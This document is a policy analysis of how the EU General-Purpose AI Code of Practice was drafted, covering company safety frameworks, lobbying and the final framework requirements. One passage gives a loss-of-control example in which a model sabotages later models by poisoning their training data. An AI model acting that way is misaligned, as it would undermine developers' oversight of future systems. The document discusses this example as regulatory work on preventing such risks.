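Anthropic had hoped from the start that its policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". The best reason to use company practice in a code was the developers' expertise. They had learned, for instance, that testing the finished product can be misleading, because a model may refuse a dangerous request that it is capable of fulfilling, and a thief who stole the weights could remove the refusals cheaply. A regulator without this experience might have tested the finished product and been wrongly reassured. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* acknowledged drawing on "industry best practice" and on providers' experience.

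Time was also short, because the code was due only nine months after the Act entered into force. Once one company has published a commitment, it is harder for others to call the same measure impossible. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve later frameworks. They calculate that a company adopting the best commitment from the twelve on each point would score three times as high as the typical company.

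The main argument against relying on the frameworks, also from this study, is that companies set their own standards. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and described thresholds in unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Several judged their risks relative to competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Anthropic had tried to prevent this in 2023 by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline. Stelling and colleagues considered the frameworks more useful for a company's own learning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

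Under OpenAI's first thresholds, the company could release a model that gave experts meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, because that counted as only a "medium" risk. There was a case for this, since such experts are few and already know a great deal. But OpenAI alone had decided that this risk to the public was acceptable.

The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different parts of a framework. Developers' experience is a good reason to copy their methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, but it gives them no special authority on how much danger the public should accept. Common thresholds would have had little scientific basis in 2024, because there was no clear method for setting an acceptable level of risk. For now, a code could more realistically require companies to justify their thresholds to the AI Office and report any changes.

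## Developers' part in drafting the first code, July to December 2024

The AI Act did not specify who would write the first code of practice. The AI Office gave the work to thirteen outside experts, so developers did not write their own rules as the platforms had done for the disinformation code. But developers had workshops with the experts that no other group had in 2024, and only developers could sign the code. The experts completed two drafts that year, and both centred the rules for models with systemic risk on a safety framework. Much of what the drafts required resembled the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published.

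### The call for participants

On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office invited model providers and others to help draw up the code. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required providers to show that they already operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so. Civil society groups needed a presence in the EU, while academics and other experts could take part from anywhere. Everyone had to sign up by 25 August, less than four weeks later and during the summer holidays.

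The AI Office opened a public consultation at the same time to inform the first draft, and received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the kick-off meeting online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The civil society project CADE reported in *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* that the Commission disclosed disagreements between providers and other participants at the meeting.

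Participants could join any of four working groups.

| Group | Subject | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald |
| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Risk management and governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake |

Safety frameworks fell to groups 2, 3 and 4. The AI Office planned three rounds of drafting and a finished code by April 2025.

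### The chairs

In the call, the AI Office described the chairs' main task as synthesising participants' submissions and moderating their discussions, but the five chairs and eight vice-chairs wrote the text and presented each draft in their own names. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome. It did not pay them. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. A majority worked at institutions outside the EU, including three vice-chairs at Stanford University. Bengio, who chaired the third group, also led the *International AI Safety Report*.

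The chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, whereas the committee behind a harmonised standard has to seek agreement among its members. Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University in Frankfurt, has since written that the chairs did adopt rules despite such opposition.

The chairs were less free in dealing with the Commission. Its influence on the code "can hardly be overstated", according to *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, a Goethe University article about Peukert's work. The chairs could not release a draft before coordinating it with senior Commission officials, who sometimes sent back detailed comments. The code would also have no legal effect until the AI Office and the AI Board had found it adequate.

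The member states had little influence at first, although codes of practice grew out of a proposal by three of them. The AI Board set up its steering group on general-purpose models only at the end of 2024, when the chairs were well into their work. According to the Commission's process page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Board heard a progress report on 10 December, nine days before the second draft came out.

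### Workshops for providers, plenaries for everyone

Model providers attended the same meetings as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, about three weeks before the first draft appeared. In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the AI Office explained that providers were the code's main addressees and should be able to discuss it directly with the people writing it. The chairs would lead with questions, some based on the companies' consultation answers. Participants could repeat what they heard but not who had said it. The AI Office promised to give all participants in the wider process a summary.

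Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that fifteen American companies, nearly half of those invited, were on the list for the provider workshops. Among them were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The French start-up Mistral was also on the list.

About 350 other organisations had access only to the working group meetings and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Most people could not unmute themselves or type comments during a meeting, though they could react with emojis. A few got speaking slots, but sometimes had to apply before seeing the document under discussion.

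Everyone could submit written comments, and participants sent 354 responses to the first draft. A company with a large policy team could make better use of this than a charity with one person following the whole process. The deadlines added to this advantage. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the comment period for the second ran from 19 December to 15 January, across the Christmas holidays.

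The chairs could also meet anyone privately. They received many requests, according to Goethe University, and the AI Office encouraged them to accept. Peukert was concerned about undue influence and kept a public diary of his meetings, listing the date, participants and subject of each.

### The first draft

The European Commission published the 36-page *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 14 November 2024. The chairs called it "light in detail" and included many open questions for participants. But its Measure 7 committed signatories to "adopting, implementing, and making available" a Safety and Security Framework describing how they would assess and reduce systemic risks.

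The Act does not expressly require a company to write a safety framework. The chairs cited Article 55 and Recital 114, which gives "risk-management policies" as an example of how to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A recital is a modest legal basis, but it was enough for a voluntary code.

Under the draft, a company would first identify how its model could cause harm, covering six types of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. It would then sort the model's dangerous abilities and tendencies into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark where the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The company would specify protections for each tier in its safety framework and estimate when its models would reach each one.

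The framework also had to state the conditions under which the company would stop developing a model, withdraw it from use or delete it, and what would allow work to resume, such as better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis. The company would check every year whether the framework was adequate and whether the company was following it, and report the result to its board.

For each model, the company would write a separate report with the test results and the reasons for its decisions. The AI Office would receive this report before the model went on the market, and it would have to be the same document that the company's managers had used to make those decisions. Both the framework and the reports would be public, apart from passages that could increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

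The chairs left the most important question open, asking participants what the tiers should be and whether "a nascent standard or a consensus" was forming. The first draft therefore required a company to set a threshold for intolerable risk but let it choose any level it could justify.

### The second draft

The chairs had three weeks between the deadline for comments and publication of the second draft on 19 December. They acknowledged that this was short and that they had concentrated on clarifying the text. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was still almost twice as long as the first, at 66 pages. It organised the rules into commitments, measures that spelled them out, and performance indicators to track them.

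Commitment 4 gathered the requirements for a framework in one place and offered companies an optional outline. The tiers were now called "risk tiers", and the worst was "unacceptable" instead of "intolerable". A company could define a tier by a model's capabilities, a harm scenario or the expected amount of harm, but had to justify its choice. It also had to explain why its safeguards would reduce an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level with a safety margin, and say when no adequate safeguard yet existed. The framework had to be ready before a new model's final training run.

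One new sentence would have required companies, where possible, to define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" and follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk was unacceptable. This could have reduced their freedom considerably, because with such guidance two developers could no longer have set very different limits on the help a model may give to someone building a weapon. But the guidance did not yet exist, and companies could use "where possible" to argue that a common scale was impossible.

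The draft indicators, which the chairs called preliminary, varied greatly in how demanding they were. One measured the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier. Its target was 100%, which a company could reach even with badly chosen tiers. Another set a target for the effort spent drawing out a model's hidden abilities. In tests for the most serious risks, engineers would spend 75% as many hours on this as on the company's largest non-safety project. None of the first three developer frameworks had set a target like that.

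Other changes made the code stricter. Companies would review their frameworks at least every six months instead of every year. They would protect unreleased model weights to SL3, a security level defined by the American think tank RAND and meant to stop well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees but not hostile states. The chairs chose that level because participants had asked for something more concrete.

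### Which terms came from company policies

Neither draft attributes any of its terms to a named company's policy. In the first draft, the chairs said they had drawn on research, international approaches, earlier EU codes and the experience of working group members. In the second, they added "industry best practice" and the experience of providers to the list.

The similarities are easier to see side by side. The second column covers the first versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies.

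| Subject | Company policies, 2023–2024 | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's ratings from low to critical, Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | Tiers of severity, including an intolerable one | Risk tiers, including an unacceptable one |
| Tests during training | At each doubling (OpenAI), fourfold increase (Anthropic) or sixfold increase (Google DeepMind) in effective compute | At regular milestones, for example each fourfold increase in effective compute | At set milestones, for example each two- to fourfold increase |
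| Stopping | Conditions for a pause (Anthropic, OpenAI); a pause as one option (Google DeepMind) | Conditions for not proceeding | Conditions for not proceeding |
| Outside tests before release | Few firm promises | Sufficient independent expert testing | Required for some risks, with exceptions |
| Reports to a public authority | None promised | A report on each model, before release | A report on each model, due at release |

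The testing interval is the clearest case. The second draft used the developers' own measure, "effective compute", and its range ran from OpenAI's interval to Anthropic's, leaving out Google DeepMind's longer one. However, the chairs gave these figures only as examples, so a company could choose another interval.

The drafts also kept the basic logic of the company policies, in which capability thresholds trigger safeguards. The chairs called this an "if-then" requirement and added an indicator to track whether the company had applied the safeguards.

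Some of this may have reached the drafters indirectly. The chairs wrote of "intolerable" risk in their first draft, as the companies had at the Seoul summit. In the second, they named the Seoul commitments as the model for a rule on disclosing whether governments or other outsiders have a say in release decisions. They also expected each signatory to keep up with the state of the art by taking account of other companies' published frameworks. A better policy at one developer could therefore raise the AI Office's expectations of the others, though a general weakening of policies could lower them.

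The drafts went furthest beyond company practice in the range of risks they covered, which included illegal discrimination, and in the role of the AI Office. The chairs based the structure of their framework largely on what developers were doing, but the regulator and much of the list of harms came from the AI Act.

### What developers asked for

The chairs explained many of their changes in boxes at the end of each commitment. The boxes show what providers and others wanted, usually without naming anyone.

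Participants disagreed most sharply over outside testing. Providers considered some of it unnecessary and objected to a strict requirement because few organisations could yet do such tests. They also feared that the requirement could become "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would need an outsider's consent to release a model. Other participants wanted mandatory tests before every release.

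The chairs compromised, mostly in the providers' favour. Under the second draft, a company needed outside assessors only for risks where it could not show that its model was at least as safe as those already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it looked for a qualified assessor in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

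There was a reasonable case for the exceptions, because requiring an outside test of every model achieves little when hardly anyone can carry one out. But the first exception was more generous than it looks, because the company itself would make the initial judgement that its model was no riskier than its competitors', before any outsider had examined the model.

The chairs also dropped the rule that the AI Office must receive the same report as the company's managers. Some respondents had called the rule onerous and warned that it could backfire, because legal departments might make staff seek approval before researching a model's risks. The chairs did not record whether these respondents were developers. The warning is plausible, but without the rule the AI Office would find it harder to tell whether a company had given it a more reassuring report than its managers received.

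Another concession concerned release decisions. The first draft required a framework to state when such decisions would need input or authorisation from outsiders, including the AI Office. The chairs now made clear that a company did not have to involve outsiders and only had to disclose whether it did.

The published drafts rarely show which company wanted what. More is known about the companies' reactions to the second draft, because Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers from early 2025. Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft told member states that it went beyond the Act. They asked the chairs, in identical wording, to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to the optional ones, a change that appears in the third draft. They also opposed a duty to check the copyright status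 of datasets obtained from others, arguing that it would reverse the burden of proof.

In the wider argument over how far a code may go, industry held that it should add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups wanted stronger safeguards such as compulsory outside assessment, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025). Article 55 is vague enough that outside testing could be called either an extra burden or a necessary part of a proper assessment.

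### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded in April 2025 that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting (reported in Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) similarly alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given privileged access to a small number of leading American companies.

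The provider workshops were the main evidence. Civil society groups had asked for their own workshop, but Corporate Europe Observatory found that they got one only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Its sources also said that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. If so, the other organisations could not answer arguments the companies had made in private.

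The investigators also questioned the AI Office's choice of contractors, a consortium of the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Insiders said the consortium prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised some written comments. Wavestone had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS's paying members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties were not illegal and did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem. Nobody has shown that the consortium altered or suppressed a comment.

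Google, however, complained in a meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. They did, but most of them could not question the chairs directly.

Peukert has defended the arrangement, pointing out that Article 56(3) treats the groups differently. The AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice", whereas civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Providers are also the only ones who have to fulfil the duties and can sign, and they know best how their technology works. The chairs could still meet anyone else who asked and could overrule the companies.

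This answers the claim that the workshops were improper. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain likewise said that they could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. But Article 56(3) did not require the AI Office to exclude other groups from the providers' discussions or to delay a workshop for them until the text was nearly settled. The article also doesn't excuse missing minutes, because the AI Office had itself promised to provide them.

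The chairs' power to overrule companies was also limited in practice, because everyone involved knew that a code no major developer signed would achieve little. A company could therefore influence the text without outvoting anyone if it could credibly threaten not to sign. Peukert himself has written that the final text reflected the "red lines" of all the key actors, including the providers.

Peukert was defending a process he had helped run as a chair. He worked on copyright, so he had less direct knowledge of how the other chairs negotiated over safety frameworks. But he agrees with the critics that only a few participants outside the companies got to speak in the plenaries.

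The drafts do not show whether Anthropic proposed its fourfold testing interval to the chairs or whether they took it from the company's published policy. Peukert's diary shows whom he met about copyright, but not what happened in the workshops on systemic risk. The other chairs are unlikely to clarify this soon, because they all signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

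## Lobbying by developers and the US government over the drafts, January to July 2025

By mid-January 2025, participants had sent the chairs 336 responses to the second draft. Over the next six months, the argument spread from the working groups to the press, a summit and diplomatic letters. Meta, Google and the US government complained that the code demanded too much of developers, while politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained in March that the third draft was too lenient. The final text of 10 July 2025 kept the safety framework and a rule on outside testing, but it had no performance indicators and required developers to publish less than the 2024 drafts did. The chairs' notes link some concessions to requests from providers. Google and Microsoft had asked for the most controversial concession beforehand, but the evidence doesn't show that the chairs made it because of those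 requests.

### Meta, Google and the Paris summit

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels on 4 February, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). He said Meta would not sign it in that form and suggested it would take its complaints to Washington. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) quotes him as saying that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience".

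In February 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the code a "step in the wrong direction" and objected to its provisions on copyright and third-party testing, DIGIT reported. He hinted that whether Google signed might depend on discussions at that month's AI summit in Paris.

At the summit, US vice-president JD Vance warned European governments that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake", Fortune (2025) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, promised there that the code would not create "any extra burden". Corporate Europe Observatory treats her promise as a reply to Meta and Google, which had attacked the code a week earlier. It may have been, but the Commission also had its own reasons to want lighter rules. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025)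 notes that Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had already listed the AI Act among "onerous" barriers to innovation.

Trade associations also lobbied national governments. BusinessEurope, a European employers' group, told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it affected how companies collect training data. A participant from a non-profit group told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The big developers had less reason to fight the safety framework requirement, since most had already published a framework or promised to.

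### The third draft, 11 March 2025

The European Commission published the third draft on 11 March, nearly a month late. It contained 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Safety and Security Framework was the first of the 16. Throughout the safety section, the chairs added notes on what they had changed since the second draft and why. These notes are the best public evidence of what lobbying achieved, although the chairs usually attribute requests to "stakeholders" without saying which.

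The chairs removed the second draft's request for a common scale of risk tiers because it contradicted another part of the same measure, which let companies define tiers in different ways. The deletion mattered particularly for safety frameworks because it left the AI Office without a common measure. The chairs still required tiers to be measurable, and asked companies to follow best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or any AI Office guidance. But tiers became compulsory only for the four risks on a new, shorter list.

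The draft gave two partial examples of tiers, which the chairs said illustrated only the structure. In one, a model reached the unacceptable tier for cyberattacks if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, for no more than human experts would cost. Before a model reached that tier, its developer would need security at RAND's SL4 level, which the draft acknowledged did not yet exist. In the other, a model reached the unacceptable tier for loss of control if it sabotaged later models, for instance by poisoning their training data.

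Some changes made the draft stricter. Companies would have to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and the theft of model weights within five. They would keep records of incidents for 36 months instead of 12, because participants had called 12 too short. The chairs also suggested that giving evaluators at least 20 working days would indicate that they had enough time for most tests.

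### The negotiators' objection

The chairs cut the compulsory list of risks to four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They moved large-scale illegal discrimination to a list "for potential consideration" that also included child sexual abuse material and threats to privacy and democratic processes.

On 25 March, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Virkkunen to protest against the draft. Seven were current or former members of Parliament, from four political groups. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states during Spain's Council presidency, so the protest came from both sides of the December 2023 deal. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", which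 they had never intended. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to reflect the Act's principles.

They argued that the chairs had confused two legal tests. The Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide whether it belongs in the top tier. Once a model is in that tier, its provider must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including risks to fundamental rights.

The chairs could point to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Discrimination arguably does not meet that requirement, because much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants. The negotiators quoted other parts of the definition but not those words. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, did address those words. It cited Recital 110, which includes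 bias, discrimination and harms to privacy among the risks that international approaches have identified. The definition supports some filtering of risks, but it also names fundamental rights, so it gives no clear reason to treat a whole category as optional.

"Entirely voluntary" was an overstatement, because the draft required a company to add a risk from the second list if the company could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the company would decide whether a risk met those conditions. The official summary also encouraged the negotiators' reading by describing these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", according to Fortune.

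A second letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), came from civil society groups and researchers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. The chairs had explained that the code would make compliance easier by using a safety framework "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content. If they were right, company practice had influenced which harms the code covered as well as how companies should test for them. Three of the code's four compulsory risks were standard in company frameworks, and the fourth, manipulation, resembled OpenAI's 2023 category of persuasion.

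The chairs also argued that other rules, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own provisions for high-risk systems, dealt better with some of the omitted risks. The civil society letter answered that duties on other companies do not release the model's provider from its own. This is a good reply for defects that arise in training, because a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may be able to detect bias but has limited means of correcting the model.

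Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for Parliament, told Fortune that there was pressure from the United States and that it would be "very naive" to think a weaker code would satisfy the Trump administration. He had met AI Office experts on the day the letter went out and left the meeting hopeful that there would be changes. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, said the drafters looked forward to engaging further with all sides.

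### Washington's letter and the missed deadline

In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the letter opposed adopting the code in its current form. A source told Volpicelli and colleagues that the letter called the code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole and offered EU officials access to American technical experts. The letter is not public, so it is unclear which provisions the US government most wanted to change. Kaplan had said in February that Meta would brief the administration, but nobody has shown that the company helped write the letter.

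The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter. It stood by the code, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. In May an EU official told Euronews (2025) that American companies were still "very proactive" in the process and had not pulled back since the change of administration. The official had an obvious interest in saying so, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later signed.

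The Commission missed the 2 May deadline. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to mounting criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The schedule had also been tight from the start, and the chairs had written in the third draft that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation.

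The other side also campaigned during the delay. In early June, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took their complaint about the AI Office's contractors to the European Ombudsman, as reported in Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). On 25 June, more than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, warning that leading developers had sharply reduced their transparency and safety testing. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they wanted compulsory third-party testing and an AI safety unit expanded to 100 staff.

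A few days later Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that a small group of American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They did not name the companies or say what the allegation was based on. If it is true, those companies could bargain over wording that the other participants had not seen. Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that some people in the EU were measuring the code's success by how many large companies signed it, and that this strengthened those companies' threat not to sign.

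In the last major appeal before publication, 46 chief executives of European companies called on 3 July for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission declined to offer a general delay "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. It published the code a week later.

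### The disputed provisions, draft by draft

The table follows the six main disputes through the four versions of the code.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Sufficient testing by independent experts | Required if the company lacks expertise or cannot show its model is as safe as others on the market | Required from November 2025, unless the model is as safe as an existing one or is a safe variant of it | Required, unless the model is as safe as an existing one or the company can find no qualified evaluator |
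| Compulsory risks | Six types, including large-scale discrimination | Still include large-scale discrimination; a separate list of optional risks | Four types, without discrimination | The same four, and a process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights |
| Performance indicators | None | Attached to the measures | None | None |
| Public disclosure | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Summaries, only where necessary |
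| Duties before release | Report to the AI Office before release | Framework ready before the final training run; report due at release | Framework ready within four weeks of notifying the AI Office; report due at release | Framework ready within four weeks of notification; report due at release or shortly after |
| Relief for small firms | General principle of simpler compliance | General principle of simpler compliance | Specific exemptions | Simpler compliance, also for somewhat larger firms |

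Google publicly objected to third-party testing, while the signatories of the June letter wanted to make it compulsory. In the third draft, the chairs postponed the requirement for outside evaluation until November 2025 because participants had said there were too few capable evaluators. They also let a company turn down an evaluator that would not protect its commercial secrets, even if that left the company with no evaluator. The chairs said both changes responded to participants' concerns. They did not identify the participants, but providers had raised the shortage of evaluators before and had the most to gain from protecting their secrets.

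The final text kept the requirement for external evaluation. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) describes it as applying "under specific circumstances", which are not rare for a leading developer. Under the third draft's criteria, a model counted as similarly safe to an older model only if it scored no higher on the relevant tests and had no additional capabilities. A company releasing its most powerful model yet could hardly meet those criteria.

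The third draft made it optional to consider the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, as Google and Microsoft had asked. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies "got their way". They may have caused the change, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. Their identical wording is good evidence that they coordinated, but it doesn't show that they persuaded the chairs. The papers that Corporate Europe Observatory saw had gone to member states, and the chairs gave a different reason for the change, based on the Act's definition.

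The same caution applies to the partial reversal in July. The final text requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying the systemic risks their model poses, though fundamental rights risks are still not among the four that every signatory must address. This change came after the negotiators' protest and partly met it. Lead members of Parliament welcomed the result as a compromise that "retains core protections". The human rights group WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, called the final version "more balanced" than the drafts but said the private sector's interests had still come first.

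The chairs dropped all the performance indicators, mainly because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit a target without achieving its purpose. They also decided that the target for engineering hours spent drawing out a model's abilities didn't suit many companies' size and structure, and wouldn't have been enough anyway. These were sound reasons. Criticism from some participants also contributed to the decision. They had complained that the rules on internal responsibility were too prescriptive, partly because they took the indicators to be compulsory. The chairs promised sharper reporting duties instead, but without indicators the AI Office has less information for comparing companies.

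The second draft of the code required companies to publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk. The chairs said that publishing such documents was already common in the industry and that they had made the change "to better align with the AI Act". That legal reason is plausible, because Article 55 of the Act contains no general duty to publish. The chairs did not record who had asked for the change. It meant that a company could comply with the code while publishing less than many developers had been publishing voluntarily.

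**Duties before release.** The chairs wrote that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" had complained that checking whether a framework was adequate, and whether the company was following it, would create too much paperwork for too little benefit. These stakeholders preferred checks after significant changes to checks at fixed intervals. The chairs said they removed the separate check on adherence to address these concerns. They also ended the fixed six-monthly re-evaluation of models. This is the clearest case of a change that resulted from providers' lobbying. Companies still had to assess whether they had followed their framework whenever they updated their report on a model.

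The third draft exempted companies with fewer than 250 staff, and a limited turnover or balance sheet, from some of the documentation in their model reports. These companies could also agree on alternative testing standards with the AI Office. The chairs set some of the details in response to participants, but Article 56(5) of the Act already provided for simpler reporting by smaller companies. Few firms can benefit from the relief in the safety section, since hardly any small company can afford to train a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

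### Whether the third draft went beyond the Act

Industry complained that the code demanded too much. The legal scholar Martin Ebers made a legal version of this complaint against the third draft in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). He argued that a code is supposed to help companies meet their duties under the Act, so it should not create new ones. Meta also complained of overreach when it refused to sign in July.

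Ebers's main example was outside evaluation. He argued that Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models and test them adversarially, but not to obtain an independent assessment before release. He made the same argument about the third draft's copyright measures, which asked companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the web crawlers behind third-party datasets had respected websites' instructions, and to reduce the risk of models repeatedly producing infringing output. He objected that unelected experts were adding these measures without proper procedural rules, and that the Commission could not approve them by implementing act, because such an act may not supplement the law. He did not claim that the measures themselves were unreasonable.

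Article 55 is worded broadly enough to weaken his case on outside evaluation. Besides testing, it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it doesn't list the permitted methods. If a company's staff cannot judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, bringing in people who can is one way to do what the law already requires. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. That would not justify requiring every company to use outside evaluators for every model, but the third draft included exemptions and so didn't require this either.

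Ebers also overestimated the code's legal force, writing that following an approved code would bring a presumption of conformity, which the Act grants only for harmonised standards. He said the drafting lacked input from Parliament and oversight from member states, although the chairs had met representatives of both. Those meetings were no substitute for a vote, but the code was not legislation.

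His objection is stronger against some of the details. The third draft required developers to run a programme giving outside researchers free credits to test their models after release, which nobody could deduce from Article 55. The best defence is that, under Article 56, a code should set out specific measures and procedures, which it could not do by repeating the Act. A company that considers a measure excessive can also decline to sign, though the Commission may still compare its approach with the code.

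In their letter, the negotiators argued that the same draft departed from the Act in the opposite direction, by being too narrow. They relied on a similar principle, that only the legislature may settle the essential rules of a law. A narrow code creates a different problem for companies because, under the third draft's preamble, the absence of a specific commitment did not release a provider from its responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company could therefore follow every measure in the code and still breach Article 55 by overlooking a serious risk that the code had left out.

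The Commission never approved the code by implementing act, so the constitutional problem Ebers foresaw did not arise in that form. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the official description of the final code as helping providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones". This description does not prove that every measure stays within the Act, but a signatory could cite it if the Commission treated a promise that went beyond Article 55 as a legal duty.

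## What the final code requires of a safety framework

The Code's Safety and Security Chapter requires a signatory whose model poses systemic risk to write a Safety and Security Framework, follow it, and report to the AI Office on how it applied the framework to each model. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that these duties would apply to between five and fifteen companies. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must set its criteria in advance and give the AI Office its reasons.

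The *Safety & Security Chapter* has ten commitments, broken down into measures, and appendices on risks, testing and security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, keeps a copy of the full text.

### Writing the Framework

The Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold for systemic risk. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, the company must confirm its Framework, which means getting whatever approvals its own rules require. It must also do this at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, so a company that wants to release quickly has less time. The company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirmation.

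Most of the Framework can be a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and reduces risk, but Measure 1.1 requires some specifics. The company must explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it would need at each level of danger. It must estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, and state its assumptions. The estimate can be a date range or a probability distribution. The company must say whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on its decisions to go ahead. The Framework must also name who is responsible for what, and say how the company will amend the document.

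The company must also choose and justify "trigger points" for extra, lighter tests between full assessments. For example, it could test each time training has used a certain amount of computing power, or when the model gets new tools or many more users.

The Framework must be "state-of-the-art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that providers accept among themselves. A company therefore can't defend a weak Framework just by pointing out that its competitors' are no better.

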